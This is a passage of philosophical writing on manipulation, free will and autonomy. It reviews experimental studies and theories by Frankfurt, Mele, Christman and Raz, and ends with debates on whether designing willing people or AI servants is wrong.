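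Two planners could choose the same embryo and the same nursery, one out of love and the other to secure his own power. Either way, the child would grow up with the same reasons for liking the clinics. The planners' motives matter a great deal to whether they wronged her, and she might feel differently about her life if she learned which of them had chosen her. But it is hard to see how a motive that did not affect her upbringing could make her a better or worse judge of the clinics.

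## Experiments on how people judge manipulated agents

Philosophers who write about Plum, Sally and Ernie often rely on how they expect readers to react. Several researchers have tested how people outside the debate react. The story in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada 2011) is close to a comparison of the two settlements, because its main character turns out the same way with or without a planner.

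Sripada recruited 240 participants online and had them read a story in which Bill sees Mrs. White jogging in the park. He hates her, thinks calmly about what to do, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Participants also read about Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination who wants White dead. Dr. Z plans to take a baby from an orphanage and raise him to kill her, scripting every major event of his childhood. This has worked on all five of the other children he has tried it on, with other targets. Half the participants read that Dr. Z carried out the plan on Bill, who never found out. The other half read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate White by chance.

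Dr. Z directs the upbringing of a child who is already alive, so the story falls between mid-life manipulation, which replaces an adult's values, and original design, which determines who will exist.

Thirty-six per cent of participants agreed that Bill killed White of his own free will when his hatred came from being raised by Dr. Z, compared with 91 per cent when it arose by chance.

Sripada wanted to know what caused this gap. Incompatibilists think people excuse Bill because the ultimate source of his values lies outside him, while many compatibilists think it is because people imagine that the manipulation damaged his mind. Sripada asked about two kinds of damage. One was bad information, such as lies about White or ignorance of right and wrong. The other was conflict with Bill's deeper self, meaning that the killing does not reflect who he truly is.

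Participants who saw more damage attributed less free will to the agent. Using mediation analysis, Sripada estimated that these beliefs about damage accounted for 82 per cent of the gap between the groups. The remainder was not statistically significant.

In a second study, 120 people read the version in which Dr. Z raises Bill, with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about White, and had core values that permitted killing her. This time 66 per cent agreed that he acted of his own free will.

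If Sripada is right, people should have little trouble with the designed residents, who are as well informed as their doubles and have no earlier self that their values could conflict with. He says he does not think stories like Ernie's make people feel that the agent is unfree, but he reports no data on them here.

### Which judgement comes first?

In *Outsourcing the deep self* (2016), Björnsson objects that two of Sripada's three statements about the deeper self mentioned Dr. Z. One included the claim that "Bill killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to". An incompatibilist could agree with this because Dr. Z was the source of the killing, without thinking that anything was wrong with Bill's mind.

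Björnsson gave the same two stories to 361 people and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed two comprehension checks. He removed Dr. Z from the statements about the deeper self and replaced a question about control with one about whether Bill deserved punishment. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for free will, responsibility and deserved punishment was 6.6 when chance had made Bill a killer and 5.1 when Dr. Z had. Björnsson estimated that 43 per cent of this drop was independent of both bad information and conflict with the deeper self.

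He then compared statistical models that put the judgements in different causal orders. The best models, in which doubts about Bill's deeper self followed from other judgements about him, fitted the answers much better than models in which those doubts came first. This suggests that people first decide that Bill isn't fully responsible, or that the explanation lies outside him, and then conclude that the real Bill did not want to kill.

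The evidence about this order is mixed. When Björnsson reanalysed Sripada's published data, the order Sripada proposed fitted better, although manipulation also seemed to have a direct effect. Björnsson distrusts that result because of the wording of the statements. Neither researcher could randomly assign people to believe that Bill's deeper self was in conflict, so both had to infer the order from patterns in the answers. Sripada's extra paragraph was meant to change this belief directly, but it had little effect. Agreement that Bill was badly informed fell from 63 to 30 per cent, while agreement that he was in conflict with his deeper self fell only from 38 to 32 per cent.

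Björnsson thinks his results favour incompatibilists, partly because of how participants rated an added statement that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing. Average agreement was 4.9 when Dr. Z had raised Bill and 2.1 when he hadn't. But the Bill whom Dr. Z hadn't raised came to hate White "completely by chance" and didn't choose the family that adopted him. If people objected to every cause beyond a person's control, they should have agreed more about him too. An incompatibilist can reply that the story never mentions determinism, so readers may have assumed that this Bill could have overcome his hatred. Björnsson also allows that people might be reacting to bypassing or to another agent's intention, neither of which he measured.

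His findings are a reason to be careful with the complaint that the designed woman's contentment isn't really hers. Someone who says this may have already decided to discount her approval, and if so, they are restating that decision without giving a reason for it.

### Separating intention from interference

Dr. Z both intends the killing and spends years shaping the killer, so Bill's story cannot show which of these matters. Phillips and Shaw varied the intention in *Manipulating morality* (2015), using stories in which a third party puts someone in a situation that leads them to do something wrong. In one story, as Murray and Lombrozo describe it, a government influences a group of workers, who then attack a village. People blamed the workers less if the government had intended the attack than if its influence was unintentional.

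This effect appeared only when the person did exactly what the third party intended. Phillips and Shaw attributed it to people's impression that the third party was controlling the person. Both versions keep the third party, and the pressure comes from the situation rather than from new values.

The need for a precise match is a problem for De Marco and Cyr, who expect people to excuse Sally even if she kills the wrong neighbour. But people might require a match in one case and not in the other, because Sally lost her old values, whereas the workers only faced a difficult situation.

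Murray and Lombrozo separated more features in seven experiments with 480 participants each. They used six stories, all about people influenced as adults. In one, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric, as the tourist planned. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman knocks over the table because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

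Across the six stories, the average responsibility rating for people in the businessman's position was 3.52 out of 7 after deliberate manipulation and 5.74 after a non-human cause. These ratings don't directly compare a manipulator with a blind cause, because the pill gives the businessman a murderous desire, while the nut only gives him an occasion to act on his own priorities. For a fair comparison, the pigeon would have to drop the same pill.

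The later experiments added features of the tourist's behaviour one at a time. It made no significant difference whether a human or a non-human started the chain of events, whether the human acted intentionally, or whether he foresaw what the businessman would do. The businessman's rating fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53, when the tourist intended the businessman's action. If the businessman himself meant to kill Cedric, his rating was also lower when the tourist intended the death (4.87) than when the tourist only foresaw it (5.44).

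Bypassing had a much larger effect. In both versions of the last experiment the tourist intended Cedric's death, but in one he dropped a nut, knowing how the businessman would respond, and in the other he used the drug. The businessman's rating was 5.42 with the nut and 3.63 with the drug.

Murray and Lombrozo also found that the businessman's intentions could lower the tourist's rating, even though the tourist acted first. Part of the effect of a manipulator's intention may therefore come from two people wanting the same result rather than from one controlling the other. The experiments with bypassing were the only ones in which the manipulator affected the victim's rating significantly more than the victim affected the manipulator's.

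They use these results against manipulation arguments. Among people who intended the death, average ratings fell below the midpoint of 4 only when someone had bypassed the person's normal reasoning. Determinism doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. So a manipulated person seems not to be responsible only when he differs in this way from an ordinary determined person.

This is a good argument against relying on cases like the drugged businessman, but it doesn't apply to Ernie, because Diana never bypasses his capacities. Murray and Lombrozo didn't test a case like his, so their experiments don't show whether people would excuse someone whose values a designer chose before he existed.

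Murray and Lombrozo suggest explaining the whole pattern by how far people think an outcome would still have followed someone's intention if circumstances had changed. Deery and Nahmias applied much the same idea to Diana. The more firmly the outcome depends on the manipulator's plans in this way, the less it seems to depend on the victim's. This explanation fits the results, but Murray and Lombrozo did not vary the circumstances or ask participants what would have happened if they had changed. Someone could test this by telling one group that the tourist had a second pill ready and another group that he had only one.

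### Ordinary readers and Professor Plum

Feltz (2013), in *Pereboom and premises*, tested the four-case argument in two experiments, which generally did not support Pereboom's predictions. As Murray and Lombrozo report, people's judgements of freedom, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four cases, and the average fell below the midpoint of the scale only when someone directly and intentionally manipulated Plum.

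The results show that ordinary readers don't begin with the verdict Pereboom wants them to reach about Case 4. The difference in ratings between the cases doesn't refute his argument, because he can accept that people will blame Plum more readily in the later cases until they compare the cases.

Feltz's second case is the closest in these experiments to original design. Murray and Lombrozo describe it as genetic programming, and Björnsson reports an average free will rating of 4.28 out of 7, compared with 4.91 for the cultural training case. On average, readers leaned slightly towards saying that the programmed man had free will, even with determinism stated explicitly.

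Feltz also tested versions in which a brain tumour replaces the manipulator. People excused Plum significantly less when the cause was a tumour than when it was an intentional agent. This is relevant to Pereboom's undesigned machine, since ordinary readers seem to think Plum is more responsible when the cause is blind. It is also the closest any of these studies comes to comparing the planner with natural selection. But readers might doubt that a tumour could produce such a specific plan to kill someone, and so assume that more of the plan was Plum's own.

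In *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* (2023), Latham and Tierney adapted Pereboom's cases to test whether the number of people manipulated affects judgments of freedom and responsibility. People judged Katie, the only manipulated person in her universe, less free and less responsible than a character in a universe where everyone is manipulated in the same way. Latham and Tierney also asked about someone who is the only determined person in her universe, extending the comparison beyond victims of manipulators.

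Visitors to the designed settlement may likewise think the residents are less free if nobody else has a designer. But adding designed people elsewhere doesn't change how any one resident came to like the clinics. People might become more comfortable with design as it became common, without learning anything new about whether it is harmless.

### From reactions to reasons

Experiments like these can show that people react to something other than what a philosopher intended. If readers excuse Bill because they think he believes lies about White, their reaction isn't evidence about a designed woman who has accurate information. But knowing what causes a reaction doesn't settle whether people are right to have it. Feltz found that emotionally stable people tended to judge manipulated agents freer and more responsible than less stable people did, yet the judges' temperament has no bearing on whether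 Plum is free. By contrast, philosophers can give reasons for thinking that bypassing matters to responsibility. They would still have to defend those reasons if most participants disagreed.

Some philosophers may answer that untrained people misunderstand the cases. Sripada replies that many participants did imagine Bill without psychological damage, as incompatibilists ask them to, and that they were the ones who tended to call him free. He adds that incompatibilists can't easily do without such reactions, since if they relied instead on a general argument that determinism removes freedom, they wouldn't need the manipulation story. Björnsson points out that philosophers also disagree about the crucial cases, and that their theories may influence what they notice.

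Björnsson's average of 5.1 means that people still regarded the manipulated Bill as mostly responsible, whereas Pereboom says that Bill isn't responsible at all in the sense that concerns Pereboom. Björnsson replies that an explicitly deterministic story might have lowered the rating further, and that the average doesn't show how large the change was, since the share of people whose answers averaged at least "agree" fell from 92 to 36 per cent. Even so, these numbers support the claim that manipulation reduces responsibility better than the claim that it removes it.

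The experiments with Bill and the businessman are also about killers, which may affect what people say about someone's real self. Björnsson cites research by George Newman and colleagues, which found that people tend to treat the feelings and beliefs they approve of in someone as part of that person's true self. If so, a keen supporter of democracy may decide that the designed woman's contentment is not truly hers, while someone who admires the administration does not doubt that it is.

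The results reported here concern freedom, responsibility, blame and causation. None measures whether people trust a designed person's approval, and trust need not depend on those other judgments. A patient might think a surgeon's domineering parents left her little freedom to choose another career, and still trust her opinion about his knee. To test the settlements, an experimenter could give two groups the same interview with a woman who praises her clinics, but tell only one group about the planner. The experimenter would then need to ask separately whether she is free, whether her praise makes the clinics seem better, and whether a doctor should respect her refusal of treatment.

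## Autonomy in people designed from the start

If Fischer is right that manipulation cases make people notice a loss of autonomy rather than of responsibility, the manipulation argument is much weaker against compatibilism, because someone can agree that Ernie lacks autonomy and still blame him for his acts. His point helps the designed residents much less, because their critics suspect that they lack autonomy.

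### Responsible but not autonomous

In a chapter of *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (O'Connor and Sandis, 2010), Fischer distinguishes autonomy from moral responsibility. He thinks autonomy requires moral responsibility, but that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. Autonomy also requires inner guidance, or "listening to one's own voice", which he admits is a metaphor.

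Fischer uses weakness of will to sharpen the distinction between responsibility and autonomy. A man who believes he ought to stay sober for his daughter's wedding, and gets drunk anyway, acts freely enough to deserve blame. So responsibility can't require people to act as they think they should. Autonomy might require this, since it seems odd to say that the man governs himself while he does what he thinks indefensible. Fischer therefore suggests that acting on one's own view of what is defensible is necessary for autonomy. He doubts that it is sufficient, because a "deferential housewife" may sincerely believe that she ought to take her cues from her husband. She would then be living by her own values even though she was following someone else's direction.

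A designed resident could be in the same position if she believed that ordinary people should leave government to the administration. It is hard to say whether someone who lives by that belief governs herself, but it is equally hard to say for her double, who shares the belief. Fischer's condition also doesn't explain why anyone would think Ernie lacks autonomy, since Ernie judges his act best and does it for that reason. If people do sense that he lacks it, they must be reacting to something else, such as his history or Diana's power over him.

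The symmetry challenge also applies to autonomy. Anyone who answers it by citing Diana has to explain how a designer can affect autonomy without affecting responsibility.

Not everyone uses "autonomy" as Fischer does. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, uses it to mean the control a person needs to be responsible. Mele's early work on manipulation is also about autonomy, though its examples now appear mostly in debates about responsibility.

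### Frankfurt on present attitudes

In Frankfurt's 1971 account, a smoker's desire for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and her wish for that desire to move her to act is a second-order volition. She smokes freely if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. The volition need not come from rational reflection or have any basis at all.

Frankfurt offered this as part of a theory of responsibility, while Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account of autonomy. Dworkin also required procedural independence, meaning that nobody has subverted the reflection by which a person comes to identify with her desires. Frankfurt did not require this. He wrote that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts", and he saw no paradox in a manipulator creating a free person.

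His view implies the same verdict on both settlements, because their residents' present attitudes match. It can still distinguish between people within a settlement. One resident may be glad that politics bores her, while her neighbour is ashamed of her own boredom and wishes she cared more. On his view, the neighbour's contentment is not fully her own, and the same is true of her double in the other settlement.

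The philosopher Gary Watson objected that adding a second level of preferences doesn't obviously help. If we can ask why a person's first-order preference should count as what she really wants, we can ask the same about her second-order volition, and about a third-order one. Frankfurt spent much of his later career trying to answer this objection.

Watson nevertheless agrees with Frankfurt that a designer could produce free people. He thinks a story about design sounds threatening partly because it leaves out what the finished person is like. Once we fill in the details, some designed people will turn out to be unfree because their designer left out an ability that freedom requires. This approach is helpful for the settlements because it directs attention to whether the designed woman can follow an argument or change her mind. But a defender of this view must also accept what it implies about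 adults whose values somebody has replaced.

### Mele's historical view

In Mele's best-known example of this kind, Ann and Beth (not the businesswomen in King's story) work for the same dean. Ann is a philosopher who enjoys working hard. Beth enjoys many other things, and the dean has failed to persuade her to be more like Ann, so he has a team of scientists give her Ann's values without Beth's consent. Beth's new enthusiasm for work surprises her, but she endorses it completely.

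On Frankfurt's view, Beth is now as autonomous as Ann, but Mele finds it natural to say that the scientists violated Beth's autonomy. Since the two women now have matching psychologies, he concludes that the difference between them must lie in their histories.

The contrast between Chuck and Sweet Sally supports the same conclusion. Chuck freely cultivated his cruelty, using what De Marco and Cyr describe as capacities to assess, endorse and sustain values, whereas Sally's capacities played no part in making her cruel.

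But bypassing these capacities isn't always serious. Mele imagines a man, Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him one extra urge to snack each day. Carl can always resist, but he gives in about 5 per cent of the time, or roughly nine times in all. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating these snacks depends on whether the urges arose normally or came from the messages.

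Mele therefore has to say which cases of bypassing matter. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he appeals to values that a person cannot shed. A value is practically unsheddable if the person, as she actually is, can neither get rid of it nor greatly weaken it. Mele counts someone as compelled to have a value if all of the following are true:

- She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
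- Because of this, she is practically unable to shed it.
- She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
- She has never had other values that would support her identifying with it, apart from values that are themselves unsheddable results of bypassing she did not arrange.

These conditions don't apply to Carl, because his urges are brief and he can resist them. They also don't apply to a smoker who hires a hypnotist to give her a lasting disgust for cigarettes. Chuck may no longer be able to shed his cruelty, but the conditions don't apply to him either, because he cultivated it himself. They do apply to Sally if she can't shed hers, because nothing in her old character would have supported it.

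The designed woman doesn't obviously meet these conditions. She can change her mind about the administration, and the planner finished his work before she had any capacities for him to bypass. If she doesn't meet them, Mele's account implies the same verdict about her as about her double.

### Christman and Raz

John Christman also thinks that a person's history matters, but he asks how she would respond to it. In his version from *The Politics of Persons* (2009), a person is autonomous with respect to a trait only if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how she came to have it. Feeling alienated means feeling constrained by the trait and wanting to repudiate it, which is more than mild regret. She must also be competent to reflect, and nothing, such as a drug or hypnosis, may distort her reflection.

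Christman's test can separate the two settlements even though their residents have the same psychology, because the residents would be reacting to different histories. Suppose each woman would be horrified to learn that someone had chosen her for her docility. The designed woman reads the planner's files and wants to be rid of her contentment. Her double looks into her own origins, finds mild winters and several generations of good harvests, and feels no such horror.

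Gudmunsen quotes a remark by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas that suggests such horror would be common. Habermas, who argued that genetic engineering threatens autonomy, thought that only "nature-like growth" allows people to see themselves as having authored their own lives. If he is right about how designed people would see themselves, many of them would fail Christman's test. But a designed adult might also read her file and find it only mildly interesting.

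A planner could get around this test, and Garnett's, by choosing people who would be pleased to learn that someone had planned them. Both women would then pass, the designed woman because she had been designed more thoroughly. Christman could reply that the planner has distorted her reflection. But she reasons as well as her double does and starts from the same values, so he would have to explain why a planner's choice of those values distorts her reflection when heredity does not.

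In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. He says she needs the mental abilities to make and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means that her choices are free from coercion and manipulation by others. Coercion reduces her options, whereas manipulation can leave them unchanged and interfere with how she forms preferences or makes decisions.

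The planner did not interfere with any process already going on in the designed woman's mind. Her preferences formed in the normal way from her temperament and surroundings, so someone could argue that she is independent. But Raz also thinks that coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's, and that they can express contempt even when they do little practical harm. That description fits what the planner did when he chose her outlook on government because it suited him, and nobody did this to her double.

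Of these theories, Raz's gives the most direct reason to treat the two women differently, because independence concerns a person's relations with other people and matching psychologies can't guarantee it. Raz also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so he could say that the designed woman is less autonomous about politics but as autonomous as anyone else in her marriage and work. Both women lack the option of changing the administration, which reduces their autonomy equally.

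It is hard to say which influences on a child threaten independence, because parents also try to shape what their children will value. A father who teaches his daughter to love arguing may make her more independent, even from him. A critic who argues that the planner threatens the independence of the person he designed can't rely only on the fact that he tried to shape her values. The critic could point instead to the planner's reason for choosing those values, which was to keep her under an administration she can't change.

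### An agent with no history

Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an adult with exactly the same psychology as the designed woman. She seems to remember a childhood that never happened. Philosophers call people who come into existence as adults instant agents. McKenna once described an instant agent created by a god, whom he called Suzy Instant, and argued that she could be as free as an ordinary woman with the same psychology.

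Instant agents test historical views because they have no relevant history. Mele's requirement is negative, meaning only that certain things must *not* have happened to a person. Nothing has happened to the woman from the swamp, so she meets it. The requirement is positive for Fischer and Ravizza, who think a person must have come to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and who can be a fair target of reactions such as resentment. The woman from the swamp has not gone through that process, even if she seems to remember doing so.

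However, a positive requirement doesn't distinguish the settlements, because the designed woman also had a childhood. Other children blamed her when she broke their toys, and she learned to blame them back, just as her double did.

The table applies the four theories to Beth, the two women and the woman from the swamp. For Raz, it considers only independence.

| Theory | Brainwashed adult | Designed person | Blind-cause twin | Instant agent |
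|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Autonomous if she wants her new desires to move her | Autonomous on the same condition | Autonomous on the same condition | Autonomous on the same condition |
| Mele | Not autonomous about values she was compelled to have | Autonomous, unless design counts as bypassing | Autonomous, unless heredity counts as bypassing | Autonomous, unless chance counts as bypassing |
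| Christman | Not autonomous if undistorted reflection would make her repudiate the change | Depends on her reaction to the planner's role | Autonomous unless her ordinary history would alienate her | Depends on her reaction to having no past |
| Raz | Not independent | Not independent, if design subjects her to the planner's will | Independent | Independent |

### Nothing to bypass

A newly designed person, like Ernie and unlike Beth, has no existing capacities to bypass. Gudmunsen explains that this is why Mele and Fischer treat design differently from manipulation.

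A defender of the historical view could use "bypassing" more broadly. Perhaps a value bypasses a person's capacities whenever she acquires it without using them, even if she doesn't have them yet. The designed woman's first values would then count as products of bypassing. But so would those of her double, who acquired hers through evolution and infancy without using her own judgement, and those of the woman in the swamp, who acquired hers from a lightning strike. The broader definition therefore makes all three victims of bypassing, while a definition that requires existing capacities excludes them all.

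A more promising reply concerns the capacities that a designed child will have later. Suppose the planner gives her a liking for the administration that no later reflection can weaken. At fifteen, she can assess her other values, but this one stays as it was. The planner made sure in advance that her judgement would have no effect on her view of the administration, whereas the scientists bypassed judgement that Beth already had.

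This explains what is wrong with some designs without requiring an earlier self whom the planner wronged. But the tenant is just as unable to open the window if rust has sealed it. The designed residents can give up opinions that turn out to be false, so their planner has not prevented them from revising their approval. If he had, their doubles would have the same problem, because the two groups are alike in the example.

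Mele seems to have had such values in mind when he stipulated that none of them moved Ernie to act. A compatibilist therefore can't excuse Ernie by saying that Diana locked his values. But under this stipulation, a designed person with different values could still be less free than Ernie.

### Do inborn desires undermine autonomy?

If values always undermined autonomy when a person acquired them before she could assess them and could never give them up, human nature would undermine autonomy too. Gudmunsen points out that people have no choice about desiring sugar and salt, and that evolved responses to danger and to newborn babies also move them to act. A mother may be unable to stop loving her baby, but it would be absurd to say that she lacks autonomy when she gets up at three in the morning to feed him.

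One possible answer is that inborn desires affect only part of a person's life. McKenna distinguishes local manipulation, which determines what someone does in certain circumstances, from global manipulation, which changes so many of her beliefs or values that it alters how she makes decisions generally. Gudmunsen extends this distinction to autonomy, so that someone can lack autonomy over certain habits or tastes and still be autonomous in general. This answer may be enough for an inborn desire for sugar, but it is less satisfactory for love of one's children, which can determine where a person lives, what job she takes and how she spends most evenings.

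Mele's condition about supporting values offers another answer. The mother may also value kindness and family life, and those values support her love for the baby. A designed resident may likewise approve of the clinics because she cares about her children's health. But Mele doesn't count supporting values that are themselves unsheddable results of unarranged bypassing. If bypassing includes inborn values, concern for one's children would probably be excluded. The designed resident and her double would then both lose this support for their approval.

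Being unable to shed a value is different from being unable to act against it. A man may crave cake for the rest of his life and still refuse it every time. Similarly, someone who could never stop feeling warmly towards the administration might still report an official for taking bribes. Her autonomy would be in more danger if the warmth always kept her from reporting the bribes, or from noticing them. That would be a defect whether a planner or natural selection had caused it.

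In practice, a planner who wants people's approval to last has a motive to make it hard for them to withdraw it, while blind causes have no motives. This is a reason to examine designed populations more carefully than others. But it doesn't count against the residents of the designed settlement, who are as able to change their minds as their doubles are.

### Engineered agents

Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's account to argue that engineering a robot deprives it of autonomy. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they adapt arguments about whether human groups can be responsible. They conclude that a robot's history would undermine its autonomy, and so its responsibility, even if it had all the capacities philosophers usually require of moral agents. They develop the same argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

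If history alone can undermine autonomy, the argument threatens designed humans too. The designed woman's ability to reason and feel remorse doesn't answer it, because the robot is also supposed to have every capacity that matters. Bales's objection to artificial servants is narrower because it relies on their being created as tools.

The usual objection is a version of the symmetry challenge. In a passage Gudmunsen quotes, Hakli and Mäkelä answer that determinism is not the issue. As compatibilists, they think a determined agent is autonomous if its choices come from its "own authentic goals and values".

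Gudmunsen argues that this answer addresses the wrong opponent. Frankfurt and Fischer also think that determined people can be autonomous, but they deny that design makes someone's values less her own. To answer them, Hakli and Mäkelä have to explain why design by engineers makes a robot's goals inauthentic when evolution doesn't do the same to ours.

Mele's account may not provide that explanation. According to Gudmunsen, Mele advises compatibilists to regard Ernie as free and responsible, although Diana planned his life at least as thoroughly as any engineer plans a robot. The argument is stronger against a robot that can never revise its goals. But if the robot has every capacity that autonomy requires, it can presumably revise them, and the only remaining objection is to its history.

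### Can an autonomous person have a designer?

Gudmunsen tries to identify the missing difference between engineers and evolution. In the thesis, Gudmunsen concludes that design usually, but not necessarily, deprives an agent of the autonomy that responsibility requires.

Gudmunsen defines design fairly narrowly. To design something is to intentionally create or modify a physical material so that the result has a function. For an agent, the function must explain a reasonable amount of the agent's behaviour. A geneticist who alters one gene to make a child resistant to cancer has therefore not designed the child. Dog breeders may have designed dogs, though Gudmunsen considers this a borderline case.

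The settlement's planner may not design anyone in this sense. He intends the residents to approve of the administration, but this explains little about their friendships, hobbies or quarrels. Merely selecting something also doesn't count as designing it. Gudmunsen thinks that a person who picks up a stick to scratch his back has not designed a backscratcher, but would have if he had attached a rough sponge to it. So a planner who edited a genome might be a designer, while one who found an identical genome among a million frozen embryos would not be. It would be strange if the woman's autonomy depended on which he had done.

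Gudmunsen's main proposal, Agentless Sources, can apply to her under either description. Under this proposal, a person does not act autonomously, and cannot be responsible for the act, if another agent's action is the act's causal source. Gudmunsen takes the idea of a causal source from Deery and Nahmias, for whom it is the earlier cause with the strongest connection to what happened.

Gudmunsen agrees with Waller that only agents can threaten someone's autonomy, but doesn't require them to intend the resulting act. Suppose Diana foresees that implanting Ernie's zygote will cause Mary to acquire a new value and act on it twenty years later, but doesn't care about this side effect. Gudmunsen thinks Diana has still manipulated Mary.

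On this account, ordinary people are generally autonomous despite the influence of parents and friends, because other people are the source of too few of their acts to undermine their autonomy. Humans also have evolved desires and dispositions that compete with attempts to steer them, which Gudmunsen describes as a protective effect. Artificial agents usually have nothing comparable, because their designer's choices account for everything from their goals to their physical limits.

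The designed residents should benefit from this protection, because they have human bodies and most of the usual human desires. The planner is unlikely to be the source of a resident's decision to marry or learn the violin, but he might be the source of her approval of the administration. As in Deery and Nahmias's original account, that depends on how well he forecasts. So she could lack autonomy about politics but have it in almost every other part of her life.

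By contrast, Gudmunsen accepts that Beth would keep her autonomy if an electrical storm, rather than a team of scientists, had given her Ann's values. To make this more plausible, the thesis compares the storm with other kinds of luck. Someone born in Nazi Germany may face terrible choices and still be responsible for what he does. But he has grown up with his values and had some chance to question them, whereas Beth wakes up with hers, so the comparison works better for the unplanned residents than for her.

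The claim that only agents can be sources that undermine autonomy has a further problem. Gudmunsen supports it with Tierney and Glick's distracted driver, who remains responsible for his crash even if a pothole is its source. Suppose a vandal dug the pothole. If digging it was the source of the crash, Agentless Sources implies that the driver is no longer responsible. But he was just as distracted as before, and most people would still blame him, along with the vandal.

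A kind designer might try to avoid being the source of people's acts by intending those people to be autonomous. Gudmunsen thinks this would usually fail, because the designer would still determine the abilities and limits that shape everything they do. On this view, being unable to fly doesn't threaten a creature's autonomy if evolution made it that way, but if a designer did, the designer is a source of what the creature does. This is hard to accept unless someone has already decided that designers matter, since the creature is unable to fly in both cases and has the same reasons for walking.

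Gudmunsen allows that a designer could create autonomous agents by leaving enough to evolution or chance, but doubts that generating desires at random could produce a coherent agent. Choosing at random from a designer's list would not be enough, because the designer would still have drawn up the list. The planner therefore couldn't make the residents autonomous about politics by holding a lottery among a thousand embryos, all of which would grow into people who approve of the administration. That seems right, since the lottery could not produce a dissenter. But the same might be true of conception in the unplanned settlement, if natural selection had left only people who approve as possible offspring.

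## The wrong of designing willing people, and what their consent can justify

The planner of the designed settlement may have acted wrongly in making people who would like being governed. The designed woman's approval may also lack authority. Either claim could be true without the other, though people often treat them as a single complaint. A man might exist only because a forger sold his mother the visa with which she met his father. The forger did wrong, but the man's choices have as much authority as anyone's. If a patient delirious with fever agrees to an operation, his agreement doesn't give the surgeon permission, even if nobody has misled him.

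The most direct philosophical debate about making willing people concerns artificial servants. It asks whether it would be wrong to make AI systems want to serve us if they had the moral status of human beings, meaning that they mattered for their own sake and as much as we do. Nobody knows whether such systems are possible.

### Servants who enjoy their work

The philosopher Steve Petersen defended making such servants in papers from 2007 and 2011. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes artificial persons to order at the press of a button. One button might produce someone who wants to do laundry about as strongly as we want to eat. Petersen thinks there would be nothing wrong with pressing it if the servant enjoyed the work and would still want to do it after reasoning well about it. He compares such servants to a person who is happy washing dishes for a living, and to Labradors,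 which people have bred to enjoy retrieving. He admits he may be mistaken.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) use the example of a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel. The cow comes to the restaurant table, introduces itself as the dish of the day and looks forward to becoming steaks. It is as intelligent as the diners and its life is no less important than theirs, but it values its life less than their dinner. They blame the cow's creators for this lack of self-respect, and propose that any AI system with human moral status should have a proper appreciation of its own worth.

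They find a case called Sun Probe harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to begin a three-day plunge into the Sun, collecting scientific data until it dissolves in ecstasy. It knows its makers gave it this ambition and is glad they did. It doesn't subordinate itself to any particular person, and the science might be worth dying for, so it doesn't obviously lack self-respect.

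Second Probe ends up with the same body and psychology as Sun Probe, apart from its memories, but it starts life as a robot child with loving robot parents. It goes to school, meets people with other values, and eventually chooses to become a solar scientist. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that Second Probe dies in the Sun more autonomously than Sun Probe does, because it had years to consider living differently. They conclude that if we make someone who can reflect on their values, we owe them a real opportunity to do so and perhaps to change those values.

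Unlike Sun Probe, the designed woman had a childhood and can change her mind. Whether she has self-respect depends on why she is content. *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes a man who has cleaned his university's cafeteria since the 1980s. He likes contributing to the university, stops professors for short intellectual conversations, and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. He doesn't regard his interests as less important than anyone else's. A resident who finds politics dull but would make a fuss if the clinic closed is like this man, while one who approves because she thinks people like her don't deserve a say is more like the cow.

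Schwitzgebel adds a requirement that the planner does seem to violate. He thinks an autonomous person tends to reconsider the values that parents and society try to instil. The person may end up agreeing with them, but this "cannot and should not be guaranteed in advance". The planner came close to guaranteeing it by choosing residents who could change their minds about the administration but were very unlikely to. The woman's double is equally unlikely to change her mind, so the planner's choice is a reason to criticise him rather than to think that the designed woman has reflected less well.

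### Manipulative designers

*Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (Chomanski, 2023) lists six objections to making willing servants. The one Chomanski developed himself, in 2019, concerns the designers' character. He grants that willing servants might do more good than harm, and could be fully autonomous on some accounts of autonomy. But he thinks anyone who made them would show the vice of manipulativeness. Following the philosopher Marcia Baron, he understands this as being too ready to arrange things so that other people act as one wants. The designers treat another person's choice of career as their own to make, and this is a fault in them even if the servant is not manipulated.

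Chomanski would criticise the designers of a servant even if the servant were only 80 per cent likely to choose a life of service. The planner therefore can't defend himself by pointing to the 300 residents who dislike the administration. On this view, he can be manipulative while the designed woman still runs her own life well.

The philosopher Maciej Musiał replied that Chomanski's objection covers many more designers than Chomanski recognised. Musiał thinks a company would still be manipulative, though less so, if it made artificial workers who had only a mild desire to work and could resign and develop other interests. Parents can avoid being manipulative by explaining things to a child and persuading her, but designers install desires in someone they cannot consult. Musiał suggests that designers could avoid it by giving the new person no inborn desires, or by letting a program choose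 the desires unpredictably. But the program would have to be free to choose a desire to hurt people. Musiał thinks ruling out this desire would also be manipulative, although it might be justified.

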